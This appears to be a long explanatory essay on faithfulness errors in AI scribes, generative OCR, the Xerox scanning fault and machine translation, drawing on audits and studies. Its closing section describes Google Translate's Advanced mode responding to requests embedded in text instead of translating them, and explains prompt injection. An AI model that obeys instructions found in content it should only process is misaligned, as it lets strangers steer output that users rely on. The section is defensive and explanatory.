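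Accuracy was worth only 20 of the 530 points available in the choice of vendors, or about 4%. A vendor's presence in Ontario was worth 159, and its willingness to accept the agency's standard contract 53. A vendor needed 371 points to pass, with no minimum for accuracy. The approved vendors averaged 405 points, including 12 for accuracy, so a vendor with average marks elsewhere could have scored zero for accuracy and still passed with 393. Supply Ontario rejected the auditor's advice to give accuracy, security and bias more weight. It argued that the weighting was appropriate once the mandatory requirements of an earlier round were included, but vendors in that round only had to attest that they complied. Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores in future.

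Two test conversations are enough to show that many products share a fault, as when 12 of 20 systems put the wrong drug in a note, but they cannot establish an error rate. All the systems processed the same recordings, so a single drug name that is hard to recognise could account for most of the 12 failures. A clean result would also be weak evidence that a system is reliable, because a system that invents something in one note out of five has a 64% chance (0.8 × 0.8) of getting through two conversations without an invention.

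The vendors also generated their notes out of the evaluators' sight. They had to attest that they had not edited the notes, but the auditor warned that a vendor could have processed a recording several times and submitted the best result. If any vendor did so, the test made its system look better than it was.

Another objection to the audit is that it tested old technology. Henry Li, an emergency physician in Edmonton, told Glauser that the tests took place in 2024 and that models had become much more accurate since then. Will Falk, a Toronto consultant quoted in Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026), added that the report does not cover current use. Both points are fair, and they are good reasons to look at studies with more notes and newer products.

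### Error rates in larger studies

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues), published in *npj Digital Medicine* in May 2025, reports a much larger evaluation. All seven authors list an affiliation with Tortus AI, a London company that Fox and colleagues class as a vendor. Doctors annotated 12,999 sentences from notes that language models had written in 18 experimental set-ups. They found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences in the notes, while 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts contained something that the notes omitted. The doctors judged 44% of the hallucinations significant, meaning they could affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*.

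Like Whisper's rate per clip, these rates per sentence add up over a whole document. If errors are independent, a note of 20 sentences has a 26% chance of at least one hallucination and a 12% chance of a significant one. The study also compared notes with transcripts, so it measured only the second stage. If a speech recogniser transcribed a word wrongly and the note repeated it, the study would not count the error, because the note would match the transcript.

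The best evidence from real consultations comes from the University of California, Davis. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, studied a pilot in July and August 2024 in which 31 doctors used a scribe for 7,545 notes. The doctors assessed 356 of the drafts with a short questionnaire:

| Problem in the draft | Share of notes |
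|---|---|
| Omitted something the doctor would have included | 18.0% |
| Contained invented information that nobody had discussed | 11.5% |
| Misattributed or wrongly included something that somebody had said | 9.3% |
| Contained an error with potential for serious harm if left uncorrected | 5.3% |

The serious errors included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the doctor had not proposed, and a statement that the patient had diabetes. If the 356 notes were typical, in two months the pilot produced about 400 drafts with a serious error.

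The doctors judged notes of their own consultations from memory, usually a few hours later. They could count only the errors they noticed, so the true rates may be higher. Most assessed fewer notes than the hospital had asked for. The doctors were also volunteers, so their experience may differ from that of doctors who start using a scribe because their employer has bought one.

In June and August 2026, Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three more recent commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. The researchers wrote 40 of the consultations and took the rest from existing research recordings or transcripts, many of them with actors as patients. One AI model searched each note for possible errors. Two models then tried to refute each suspected error by checking the note against the transcript, and a third settled disagreements. By this method, 31.3% of the notes contained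 at least one confirmed error.

Some of these errors might not occur in ordinary use, because the products had no access to a patient record. When the patient's name was inaudible in one consultation, the note called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug. A scribe connected to the clinic's records could have taken the name from there. Excluding invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%. Newer technology has therefore not removed the problem, but because the methods differed, the results can't show how much the products have improved since the Ontario tests.

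The study also provides evidence that the second stage can cause errors on its own. One of the three products received written transcripts instead of audio, and 21.3% of its notes still contained a confirmed error. The two products that received audio had higher rates, 40.4% and 42.3%, but they also differed in other ways, so the gap does not measure the effect of speech recognition.

The 31.3% depends heavily on how strict the checkers were. When Fox and colleagues gave a model the same candidate errors with two different instructions, it confirmed 9.3% under the strict instruction and 79.0% under the lenient one. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error, depending on the standard. Two clinicians reviewed samples of the errors confirmed under the strict standard and upheld 32 of 33, but they also judged all 13 rejected candidates in their samples to be real errors. Either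 the strict standard excludes many genuine mistakes, or clinicians tend to accept any candidate error they are shown.

Notes written by people also contain unsupported statements. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study in which reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of doctors' own notes of the same consultations. In another study they cite, raters who did not know who had written the notes scored those from 11 scribe products below those from human note-takers on every measure. A small trial, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, found the AI notes better overall. Across 18 pairs of notes from the same appointments, the AI notes scored clearly higher for thoroughness (4.56 out of 5 against 3.94) and slightly lower for accuracy (4.67 against 4.83). A more thorough note gives the next doctor more information but also contains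 more statements to check.

### What social workers reported

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that studies the effects of data and AI on society, published *Scribe and prejudice?* in February 2026. Its researchers conducted 39 interviews in 2025 across 17 local authorities in England and Scotland, mostly with social workers who had used AI note-takers. The interviews reveal how people use the tools under pressure, which a test with simulated consultations cannot do, but they are too few to measure how often errors occur.

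Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* (2026) reports that one social worker found a tool had "indicated that there was suicidal ideation", although the person had "at no point" talked about it. The social worker caught the statement before it entered the case record. If nobody catches such an error, other professionals may read it years later with no reason to doubt it, and the person may have to disprove something they never said.

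Other errors did reach official files. One social worker described colleagues' notes in children's files that contained wrong names or a conversation about somebody's cat. Oliver Bruff, one of the institute's researchers, told the CELCIS webinar that no interviewee reported such lapses in their own work, but several had seen them in colleagues' work. People are unlikely to report errors they have overlooked, so the interviewees' accounts of colleagues' files are probably more reliable than their accounts of their own.

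The same interviewees were "overwhelmingly enthusiastic" about the tools, according to Parker (2026), in an article also called *Scribe and prejudice?*. Some saved only a few minutes here and there, while others halved the time they spent on documents. Several could finish work on time for the first time in years, and some neurodivergent staff found the job more manageable with the tools. Many also said they listened better when they did not have to take notes. In Dumfries and Galloway, staff in the first team to try Magic Notes saved up to nine hours a week on average, according to Morgan.

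Parker, an associate director at the institute, accepts that a carefully used tool may produce records as good as an overstretched social worker's own notes, or better. This is a reasonable defence of the tools. Morgan's notes, for instance, became shorter and less detailed as the workload grew over the years. But invented content does a different kind of harm, because a later reader can see that a two-line entry is incomplete but may mistake an invented risk of suicide for a real finding.

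### Who checks the note

Defenders of these tools generally answer that a professional reads every note before anyone relies on it. Li told Glauser that regulators hold the doctor responsible for verifying the note, as they do with dictation. Bolu Ogunyemi, president of the Canadian Medical Association, compared the scribe to a medical student who writes notes for a doctor to correct. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, likewise says the inaccuracies that the Ontario auditor identified are manageable if people review the notes and buyers exercise discipline.

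In Ontario, OntarioMD had told doctors in its guidelines to review the notes, but the approved systems did not have to make doctors confirm that they had done so. The auditor recommended that the software require this confirmation. Supply Ontario agreed to explore with vendors whether future contracts could include this requirement.

According to CJME, Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, replied that practitioners will always review the notes before they make a decision. Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate* (2026) also quotes him as saying that the errors were "not actually in operational use with doctors". The evaluators did find the errors before doctors bought the systems, but the agency then approved all 20 of those systems, and the audit contains no evidence that the vendors had corrected the faults first. The audit also did not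 measure whether practitioners always review the notes.

In the Davis pilot, Taylor and colleagues had editing data for 960 notes. Doctors left 14.9% of them unchanged, and in the median note they changed 9% of the words. The averages for individual doctors ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Doctors may have reviewed the notes they left unedited, since they found no problems in 68% of the drafts they assessed. The wide range suggests that doctors have very different ideas of what a review involves, although some of the variation reflects their specialties and writing styles.

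Social workers differed just as much. Bruff described some who checked the text line by line and saved no time, and others who spent two minutes looking for glaring errors before pasting the note into the council's system. They differed even though, according to CASCAIDr (2026), a British organisation that summarised the study, the tools already require the worker to sign off the output before anything moves forward. A confirmation button like the one the Ontario auditor proposed would record who accepted a note and might prompt some doctors to read more carefully, but it cannot show whether the person who accepted the note read it.

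Some managers want the check to involve more effort. In Dumfries and Galloway, the social worker must edit every note and copy it into the case system by hand, and Morgan would refuse to use a tool that could write to the system directly. Other councils are considering software that would transfer the notes automatically. That would save more time but remove a step in which somebody has to handle the text.

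Councils also disagree about when human review is enough. Some ban the tools from statutory assessments, decisions about a person's mental capacity and work to protect people from abuse. Others allow them in statutory work if the person consents and the social worker reviews the output. Some police forces prohibit AI recording in joint meetings, so the rules can differ between meetings about the same child.

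In nearly all these arrangements, the person who signs the note is responsible for it. According to the Ada Lovelace study, quoted in the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*, "Social workers assume full responsibility for AI transcription tools". The researchers warned that social workers could face professional or legal consequences for errors the software introduced. This is fair when the worker was present at the conversation, has time to check and can recognise the error, but less fair for faults that no single note reveals. Parker gives the example of a slight but persistent gender bias in summaries, which a social worker would find harder to spot than a plainly false statement.

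Checking also takes time, and saving time is the main reason for buying the tools. Parker argues that councils should reserve part of the saved time for reviewing notes. The interviews suggest that some managers want to use it differently. One wanted to test whether AI could let social workers make two home visits a day instead of one.

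## Scanned documents, from the Xerox fault to generative OCR

Some Xerox office machines changed numbers in scanned documents for eight years before anyone outside the company made the fault public. The machines contained no generative model and were saving the pages as images, which should not alter their content. David Kriesel, a computer scientist then working on a doctorate at the University of Bonn, discovered the fault in July 2013 when he scanned a building plan.

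Each room on the plan had a small box showing its floor area. TechCentral.ie's *Xerox scanners found to sometimes alter numbers* (2013) gives three of the areas as 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres. In the scan, the 21.11 and the 17.42 had both become 14.13, according to Graham Cluley's *Amazing Xerox scanner flaw can mangle numbers in your documents*. Kriesel had switched off character recognition, so it did not cause the error. The error was noticed only because a room labelled 14 square metres was plainly larger than its neighbour, labelled about 22, as Kriesel recounts in *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*. In a table of costs scanned some weeks earlier, a 65 had become an 85, which stood out because the figures in such tables usually rise from row to row.

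A WorkCentre 7535 made the same errors every time, while a WorkCentre 7556 produced different wrong numbers in each of three runs. Scanning the plan twice would therefore have exposed the fault on the 7556 but not on the 7535.

### How JBIG2 reuses parts of a page

The altered files used JBIG2, an image format designed for scanned text. A printed page contains the same few dozen shapes over and over, and software can save space by storing each shape once. Kriesel's *First assumptions on the xerox scan error cause* describes a dictionary of reusable image patches, which works roughly like this:

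1. The software cuts the scanned image into small patches, many of them about the size of a character.
2. It compares each patch with the patches already in the dictionary.
3. If no stored patch is similar enough, it adds the new one.
4. If a stored patch is similar enough, it discards the new one and records only which stored patch to use and where.
5. When somebody opens the file, the viewer pastes the stored patches into the recorded positions.

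Whether the software swaps characters depends on what counts as similar enough in the fourth step. At 200 dots per inch, a digit in 7-point Arial is only about 14 pixels high, and a 6 differs from an 8 mainly in the few pixels that close the upper loop. If the software tolerates that much difference, it discards the 6 and pastes in an 8. Kriesel printed a page of numbers in this font and size, scanned it and found many such swaps. A patch can also hold several characters, which would explain how the entire figure for one room's area could replace another's.

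The false digits looked perfect because they were real digits from the same page. An 8 that replaced a 6 had the right typeface, size and sharpness, down to a small dent on its left side that Kriesel recognised from the genuine 8s. Ordinary compression damage blurs a digit, so the reader can see that it may be wrong.

JBIG2 also has a lossless form, in which the software stores the differences between each discarded patch and its replacement so that the viewer can restore the original. Kriesel concluded that Xerox had left out this correction, so the fault lay in how the machines used the format.

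### The warning, the factory settings and the patch

The machines offered three quality settings called normal, higher and highest. A small notice beside "normal" on a web page for administrators warned of character substitution, and two more notices appeared in a manual of about 300 pages. Someone standing at the machine would have seen none of them. Xerox's support staff did not know about the problem, and those who visited the company where Kriesel had found it were amazed. A reader of Kriesel's blog eventually pointed out the notice.

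The "higher" setting made the scans on Kriesel's machine look worse and left some characters unreadable, but far fewer numbers changed. In *Possible workaround for character substitutions in xerox machines*, Kriesel considered this an improvement because a user who sees an unreadable character knows to scan the page again.

On 6 August, Kriesel spoke by telephone with Rick Dastin, a Xerox vice president, and Francis Tse, an imaging engineer. According to Kriesel's *Conference call with Xerox*, they explained that the "normal" setting deliberately gave up some data integrity for smaller files, and that it was not the factory setting, so somebody at the company must have selected it. All three agreed that the setting names could mislead people, since a user could easily assume that "normal" was good enough for ordinary work.

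The next day Xerox announced that customers "will not see a character substitution issue" with the factory settings, which were "higher" quality and at least 200 dots per inch. Two days later, Kriesel reproduced the fault at "higher" quality and 300 dots per inch. He then found altered numbers in all three compression modes, as *All three compression modes mangling numbers on Xerox WorkCentre 7545* reports. On 12 August Xerox confirmed that a software bug could change numbers in every mode.

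In a question-and-answer sheet issued the following day, Xerox (2013) still called substitution "unlikely" for normal office documents at the factory settings. It associated the problem with "stress documents", which have small type or stray pixels or have been scanned repeatedly. Substitution may well have been unlikely in most letters and memos, but building plans and cost tables often use small type, and a wrong digit matters more in them.

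The sheet also said that the fault affected only scanning to a file, and that printing, copying and traditional faxing worked correctly. A user could not have told from the machine itself that its scans were unreliable even though its photocopies were reliable.

Xerox's first patches, released on 22 August, removed pattern matching altogether. Kriesel could not establish how many of the hundreds of thousands of affected machines received them, because Xerox sold through dealers and had no central list of customers. The patches could not repair old files, which no longer contained the discarded parts of the image. Kriesel, who calls his legal assessment amateurish, argues that such scans have no legal value even when they are correct, because nobody can prove which digits were on the paper. That is probably too strong, since courts can weigh imperfect evidence, but a company that had shredded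 its originals would have had little other evidence if someone challenged its scans. According to Kriesel, Germany's federal office for information security banned JBIG2 for archival use in March 2015.

### How generative OCR differs from older recognisers

The Xerox software matched shapes without using the meaning of the numbers. It labeled a large room with a small area and put an 85 where the order of the table called for a 65, and these inconsistencies exposed the fault. A generative model uses context to produce text, so its errors tend to fit their surroundings.

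Older OCR programs such as Tesseract and Kraken read along a line of text and work out which characters the image most likely shows. This ties the length and alphabet of the output closely to the image. A vision-language model instead writes the page token by token, much as Whisper's decoder writes a transcript, and can keep writing after the text on the page ends. Karamolegkou and colleagues compared five such models with Tesseract and Kraken on 90 scanned pages of Ancient Greek editions and about 3,200 lines from Arabic books. Only the vision-language models produced long repetitions of one word, formatting code that was not on the page, or Latin letters in the middle of Arabic lines. Each fault affected fewer than 3% of any model's Arabic lines.

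People often say that older programs leave visible garbage while generative ones leave plausible text. The study supports this only as a tendency. It counted how often a misread word came out as another real word:

| System | Greek | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Five vision-language models together | 27% | 45% |
| Tesseract | 21% | 34% |
| Kraken | 17% | 22% |

More than half of the vision-language models' misreadings were still not real words, and about a third of Tesseract's misreadings in Arabic were real words. A reader who relies on garbled words to spot errors will miss some with either kind of tool, but more with the generative kind.

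Some actual misreadings from the Greek pages show how much easier one kind of error is to notice:

| Printed on the page | Output | What the reader sees |
|---|---|---|
| προσβολὴν ("attack") | προσδολὴν | A word that does not exist |
| Παῦλος ("Paul") | ΠάULO | Greek and Latin letters mixed |
| αὑτοῖς ("to themselves") | αὐτοῖς ("to them") | A common, correctly spelt word |

The two forms in the last row differ only in the direction of a tiny hook over the second letter. This counts as one wrong character out of six, but it changes who receives whatever the sentence describes, and the new sentence may read just as well as the old one. A language prior would favour the second form because it is much more common in Greek, but the hook is also hard to see, so the error could be a simple misreading. Accents, breathing marks and similar details made up 37 to 57% of the vision-language models'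 errors in Greek, compared with 16 to 17% for the two older programs.

The experiment with altered characters, described earlier, separates the two kinds of tool more clearly. When the researchers instead changed only the order of the words, the effect was small for every system. The models seem to rely more on how words are usually spelt than on which word usually comes next.

### Silent correction

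Silent correction occurs when a tool corrects an error in the source without marking the change. Lee and colleagues, who had 15 systems transcribe pages with deliberately altered words, also sorted the errors each system made on those words. When Tesseract, the older program docTR and Google's Gemini-3-Flash got a scrambled word wrong, they never restored the original. Restorations made up 24% of the errors for GPT-5.4-mini, 27% for Qwen3.5-4B and 59%, the highest share, for olmOCR, a model built specifically for reading documents.

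These are shares of the errors, although the paper sometimes describes them as shares of all the altered words. olmOCR got only 4.8% of the scrambled words wrong, so it restored about three in every hundred. Silent correction on clearly printed pages is therefore rarer than the "prbolem" example suggests. Because it is rare, a user who checks a few misspellings and finds them intact may wrongly conclude that the tool never corrects anything.

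Gardella and colleagues found an example of this inconsistency in the Uruguayan documents. Qwen 3.6, the most accurate model on a typical page, corrected the misspelling "avejas" but kept "permamentes", a misspelling of "permanentes" (permanent). "Avejas" is one letter away from both "abejas" (bees) and "ovejas" (sheep), so correcting it means choosing between two words. A human editor would face the same choice but could add a note.

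The extra errors in the surrounding text outnumber the corrections. An average English page in the experiment by Lee and colleagues had 599 words, about 44 of them scrambled. At the error rates they report for Qwen3.5-4B, the model would get about one of those 44 words wrong and about 12 of the other 555. Bad spelling in parts of a letter could therefore also worsen the transcript of sentences that the writer spelt correctly.

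Qwen3-VL-4B seems to register the misspelling. When the researchers highlighted single words on the page and asked the model to read them, its calculations at one early stage gave the parts of the image with scrambled words about twice as much weight as those with intact words. The model restored a word only when its internal representation of the scrambled form stayed close to that of the original. In other cases it returned a prominent word from elsewhere in the document. In an article about disruptive innovation, for instance, it read "Leonardo" as "innovation", whichever way the researchers had altered the name.

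Larger models do not seem to solve the problem. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the 27-billion-parameter version made fewer errors on clean pages than the 4-billion-parameter version, but scrambling harmed both about equally. An instruction not to correct anything helps, but it raised Qwen3-VL-4B's word error rate on unaltered pages from 0.29% to 0.66%.

Some people deliberately add the correction by having a language model edit the finished text. Karamolegkou and colleagues tried this with a corrector that could not see the page. It lowered Tesseract's median character error rate in Greek by 0.9 percentage points, but raised Kraken's in Arabic from about 3% to more than 7% and made roughly seven in ten Arabic lines worse. Such a corrector can do little to improve a transcript that is already good, and it cannot distinguish an OCR mistake from an unusual word that is on the page.

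### Names, codes and hidden characters

Context can often identify a damaged word, but it helps little with a surname, a date or a serial number. Gardella and colleagues tested 17 systems on 175 pages from microfilms made mainly under Uruguay's military dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. Besides the swapped names and countries mentioned earlier, they found that some vision-language models added names to lists of people, even where the text was clear. Investigators use the archive to identify victims and reconstruct state violence, so an added name could wrongly place someone on a list.

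A model's priors can favor the wrong language. Surya-OCR corrected Spanish spelling less than the other vision-language models did, but it often chose an English word where the image was ambiguous.

Product codes are a good test because systems can't use expectations about language to guess them. Lee and colleagues took 150 real documents about product compliance and had systems find the ten-character codes that Amazon assigns to products, such as B0CNSR37BD. In the direct method, a vision-language model read the page images and returned the codes. In the two-step method, an OCR system transcribed the page and a separate language model then picked out the codes from the text. The F1 score combines the share of codes found with the share of returned codes that were right, and reaches 100% only if both are perfect. The median score was 68.6% for the direct method and 93.5% for the two-step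 method. Scores for the direct models ranged from 35.3% for Qwen3-VL-4B to 93.8% for Qwen3.5-4B.

This does not show that older OCR reads codes better, because the best two-step system, at 99.1%, used MinerU2.5-Pro, a vision-language model specialised in documents, while Tesseract reached 86.4%. The direct models had to find the codes as well as read them, so some of their failures may not have involved misread characters.

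Damaged documents can also have characters that are missing altogether. *Seeing is Believing?*, a June 2025 paper from researchers at ByteDance, introduced a test called KIE-HVQA with 400 questions about identity cards, invoices, receipts and prescriptions. The researchers blurred or covered some of the characters in each answer. A model had to transcribe the clear characters and the damaged ones that were still recognisable, and leave a space for those that were gone. In their example, the word "Beautiful" has its "e" partly covered and its "ti" completely hidden, so the correct output is "Beau" and "ful" with a gap between them.

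Most readers would correctly fill in the "ti" without hesitation. But if two digits of an identity number are hidden, a guess has a 1 in 100 chance of being right, assuming all combinations are equally likely. A model that fills both gaps the same way will produce a number that looks complete but is almost certainly wrong.

The test measures how closely each answer matches the correct one, character by character, with 100 as a perfect score. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 35.0, OpenAI's GPT-4o 30.2 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 26.6. Three sizes of InternVL3, an open model, scored between 7.0 and 15.3. The researchers then trained a small version of Qwen2.5-VL to report what it could not read, and it scored 58.1.

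The low scores probably exaggerate how badly the untrained models read. GPT-4o scored lower on the fully legible characters (22.8) than on the damaged ones (36.1), which makes little sense if the scores measure only reading. The answers had to sort characters into clear and unclear, and a model not trained to do this could lose points for putting a correctly read character in the wrong group. The trained model's lead therefore comes partly from its training on the answer format. The models are also well over a year old. The behaviour of newer models on the unreadable region in the Uruguayan test of July 2026 is better evidence that the problem persists.

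### Better averages on hard pages

For all these faults, generative OCR can be far more accurate than what it replaces. The Uruguayan pages are dark, speckled microfilm images, and on a typical page the difference is large:

| System | Type | Median character error rate | Mean character error rate | Median word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6, reasoning mode | General vision-language model | 1.7% | 11.2% | 5.0% |
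| Surya-OCR | Specialised vision-language model | 4.0% | 8.9% | 11.4% |
| docTR | Older recogniser | 5.7% | 10.2% | 25.2% |
| Tesseract | Older recogniser | 11.9% | 20.9% | 29.6% |

The whole archive has more than three million pages. A historian who searches it for a word will miss more than a quarter of the occurrences if the text has Tesseract's typical error rate, but only about one in twenty with Qwen 3.6. Readers may never see the occurrences that a search misses, so critics of generative OCR should count this lost evidence alongside the invented names.

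The advantage is even clearer in languages that the older programs handle badly. On the clean Korean pages that Lee and colleagues prepared, Tesseract got 40.1% of the words wrong and olmOCR got 4.0% wrong. With an error rate that high, Tesseract is unlikely to preserve Korean misspellings reliably.

Two results limit the case for the new models. First, on the Uruguayan pages, docTR had a slightly lower mean character error rate than Qwen 3.6, because Qwen's occasional severe failures raised its average. Models sometimes skipped large parts of a page or repeated text endlessly, often after a row of dots. Second, an older program can match or beat the new ones if trained on the right material. Karamolegkou and colleagues used versions of Kraken trained on similar Greek and Arabic books. In Greek, Kraken tied with the best vision-language model at a median character error rate of 4.1%, but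 it transcribed 53% of lines without error, against 27% for that model. In Arabic, Kraken's error rate was 3.1%, against 10.5% for the best vision-language model.

Most archives do not have a recogniser trained on their own documents, and training one requires pages that people have already transcribed. Without one, an archive's practical alternative to a vision-language model is often a program like Tesseract or no searchable text at all. Karamolegkou and colleagues warn against treating their results as a general argument against vision-language models, since linguistic expectations can help recognition when they add to the evidence on the page.

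### Where correction is harmless and where it destroys evidence

Silent correction does little harm when people use the text to find or understand a document and nobody draws conclusions from its exact characters. A search index benefits, because someone who types "problem" will find a page where it is misprinted as "prbolem". The same is true of a rough summary, or of text that a screen reader speaks to a blind user who wants to know what a letter is about. Modern prose contains enough repetition that most small changes leave the meaning intact.

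Correcting an error in a transcript destroys evidence when the error carries information. If two anonymous letters contain the same unusual misspelling, an investigator may suspect that one person wrote both, and a transcript that corrects one of them hides the link. Scholars who edit ancient texts use shared copying mistakes to work out which manuscript a scribe copied from. Historical spellings can help to date a document or show where its writer came from. A teacher assessing a pupil's spelling needs to see every mistake, and a lawyer may need to know that a contract misspells a party's name.

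Altered numbers, names and codes belong with these cases even when the source contains no mistake, because a reader cannot recover the originals from context. The harm is also harder to undo if only the text survives. OCR normally leaves the page image intact, so a reader who suspects an error can check the text against it. The Xerox machines altered the image itself, so a reader could check it only against the paper original, if that still existed.

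For legal documents, historical manuscripts and forensic work, Lee and colleagues recommend older OCR programs or carefully selected specialised models. Their results show that the choice of model matters more than whether it is specialised. olmOCR, a specialised model, had the highest share of restored words, while Gemini-3-Flash, a general-purpose model, restored none. An archive can run the same kind of test on a few dozen of its own pages by checking whether misspellings, names and numbers come through unchanged.

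## Machine translation that departs from its source

A reader cannot check a translation against its source character by character, as they can an OCR transcript, because languages divide up meaning differently and a translator always has to choose words that the source does not determine. A good translation can therefore contain words with no counterpart in the original, as long as the original supports their meaning.

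### Choice of wording and added content

Google Translate offers a quick mode and a slower one called Advanced, which uses Google's Gemini model. Engadget's *Google Translate now offers Gemini-assisted translations* describes a test of both on a passage from Molière's play *Le Misanthrope*. The quick mode translated "il est bon à mettre au cabinet" as "he's fit for the closet", and Advanced translated it as "it's fit to be thrown in the toilet". The French "il" can mean "he" or "it", and "cabinet" has several meanings, so any translation requires a choice between them. Advanced also used "thrown" where the French verb means only "put", a free rendering that suits an insult and adds no fact.

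Human translators sometimes add more than this, for example by spelling out an abbreviation foreign readers would not know. Vasileva and Sim (2026), of the commercial translation business Language Weaver, accept such additions from language models when they help the reader. In *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, they contrast these with invented additions. In one example, an English sentence warns about "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" without naming a country. In the Dutch translation, the program is North Korea's. That may well be right, but the sentence could also come from a text about Iran, and a Dutch reader has no sign that the name is a guess.

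Vasileva and Sim sort unsupported output by how far it departs from the source, which they call detachment:

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Oscillatory | The Italian word "aspetta" ("wait"), repeated hundreds of times |
| Detached | An apology for declining to translate a sentence |
| Partially detached | A translation with a chatty opening such as "Certainly!" |
| Minimally detached | "North Korea" in the Dutch sentence |

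The last kind is the hardest to detect automatically. One of their programs matches each word of the translation to a word in the source and flags any run of two or three words that match nothing. It deliberately ignores single unmatched words, because a stricter setting would flag too many legitimate choices of wording. Their test sets contain 22 such additions in 197 segments, but translators had already commented on these segments, so the share doesn't show how common such additions are in ordinary output.

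### What triggered inventions in earlier systems

Before general-purpose language models, the standard tool was neural machine translation, in which a network learns only from sentences paired with their translations. *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) gives an example in which a model translated a German sentence about rigorous inspections into English that begins "blood alone moves the wheel of history". The researchers had deliberately trained the model on bad data, so the example illustrates the fault but does not show how a commercial product behaved.

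The first of the two triggers they studied was memorisation. They trained ten German-English models on different parts of a collection of 160,000 sentence pairs, and looked for sentences that a model translated much better if it had seen them in training. They then tried putting each of 30 common words, one at a time, in front of each sentence. Of the 100 most memorised sentences, 51 produced a drastically different translation with at least one of the words, compared with 1 of 100 random sentences. The gap shrank to 8 against 4 when the researchers counted only exact matches as evidence of memorisation, so its size depends heavily on how memorisation is measured.

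The second trigger was mismatched training data. The team added 21,000 pairs in which the English was unrelated to the German. In one version, many different German sentences shared the same few wrong translations. The resulting model translated a remark about an unpleasant situation as a football player's comment on a victory, while a model trained without the bad pairs translated it correctly. Whisper's "thanks for watching" probably has a similar origin.

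Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023), in *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, measured how often such failures occurred without any tampering. They tested M2M-100, a family of models that covers 100 languages, on sentences from Wikipedia. For translation between English and 32 other languages, the average rates depended on how much training data each language pair had:

| Training data for the language pair | Smallest M2M model | Largest M2M model |
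|---|---|---|
| Little | 15.2% | 11.2% |
| Moderate | 0.25% | 0.03% |
| Plenty | 0.025% | 0% |

A few very bad language pairs raise the averages in the top row, where the median for the largest model is only 2.2%. The near-zero figures in the bottom row partly result from the method, because the researchers had set their main detector to flag about 0.02% of translations between well-covered languages. The difference between the rows is far too large for that setting to explain.

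The models invented content more often when translating out of English than into it, with average rates of 4.1% and 2.3% for the middle-sized model. Rates were not consistently higher for medical texts than for Wikipedia. Some inventions contained toxic language, including more than one in eight of those in Tamil, and the researchers found toxic sentences identical to these inventions in the models' web training data.

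A much smaller model called SMaLL100 averaged only 2.4% on the pairs with little data. It has a full-sized encoder but a decoder with a quarter as many layers, and Guerreiro and colleagues suspect that this makes it depend more on the source. Its training data also gave every language pair equal weight, so the design may not fully explain the result. Its translations were not necessarily better in other respects.

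The same study included the March 2023 version of ChatGPT, which failed in different ways. It sometimes wrote in the wrong language, kept writing after the translation was complete, or declined to translate. In one case it replied that it could not translate a sentence into Vietnamese because the sentence was in English.

### The chief minister reported dead

On 15 July 2025 Siddaramaiah, the chief minister of the Indian state of Karnataka, posted a message in Kannada, the state's main language, paying his respects to B. Saroja Devi, an actress who had died the day before. Meta's automatic English translation read "Chief Minister Siddaramaiah passed away yesterday", according to NDTV's *Meta Apologises After Facebook's Auto-Translation Declared Siddaramaiah Dead*. NDTV reports that the false translation appeared on Facebook, but Orie reports in *Meta apologizes after auto-translation mistakenly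 announces Indian state chief minister's death* that it appeared on Instagram.

The translation attached a death reported in the source to the wrong person, likely because of word order. Kannada puts a descriptive clause before the noun it describes, so a sentence about the minister honouring an actress who died yesterday can begin with the minister's name followed directly by "yesterday" and "died". In English word order, that sequence would mean that the minister died. A detector that looks for words without a counterpart in the source would probably miss the error, since every word of the false statement could come from the original.

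Siddaramaiah's media adviser complained to Meta in writing. According to the fact-checking site Digiteye, the minister's team also publicly criticised the translation, calling such errors "especially dangerous when it comes to official communications". His account deleted the original Facebook post and published a clarification, although the Kannada text had been correct. Below the English version, Facebook had invited readers to rate the translation, which only those who could read the Kannada could do.

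On 17 July, a Meta spokesperson apologised and said the company had "fixed an issue that briefly caused this inaccurate Kannada translation", according to South First's *Meta apologises for inaccurate Kannada translation, claims to have fixed issue* (2025). Meta did not explain in the statement what the issue was or how many people had seen the false report. Without knowing the cause, nobody outside Meta can judge whether the fix covered only this message or similar sentences too.

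### Text to translate and text to obey

In February 2026, users found that Google Translate's Advanced mode sometimes answered a question in the text they entered. Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* (2026) reports that this happened only with certain languages and that switching to the older Classic mode prevented it. Google had not commented when the article appeared on 9 February.

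The likely cause is that Advanced mode runs on a language model trained to follow instructions. The model receives the company's instruction to translate and the user's text as one sequence of tokens. Developers can mark where the instruction ends and the text begins, but the model only learns through training to treat the two differently, and nothing enforces the separation. If the text contains a request, the model could plausibly translate it or respond to it, and most of its training has rewarded responding. Security researchers use the term "prompt injection" for cases where text that a model should only process changes what the model does.

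A conventional neural translator is trained only on sentences and their translations, so it learns to turn a question into the same question in another language. If Classic mode works this way, that would explain why it kept translating.

The users in the Android Authority article were experimenting with text they had chosen themselves, and an odd answer did them no harm. A more serious possibility is that a stranger sends someone a message containing words that change its translation. A recipient who can't read the original would be unlikely to notice.

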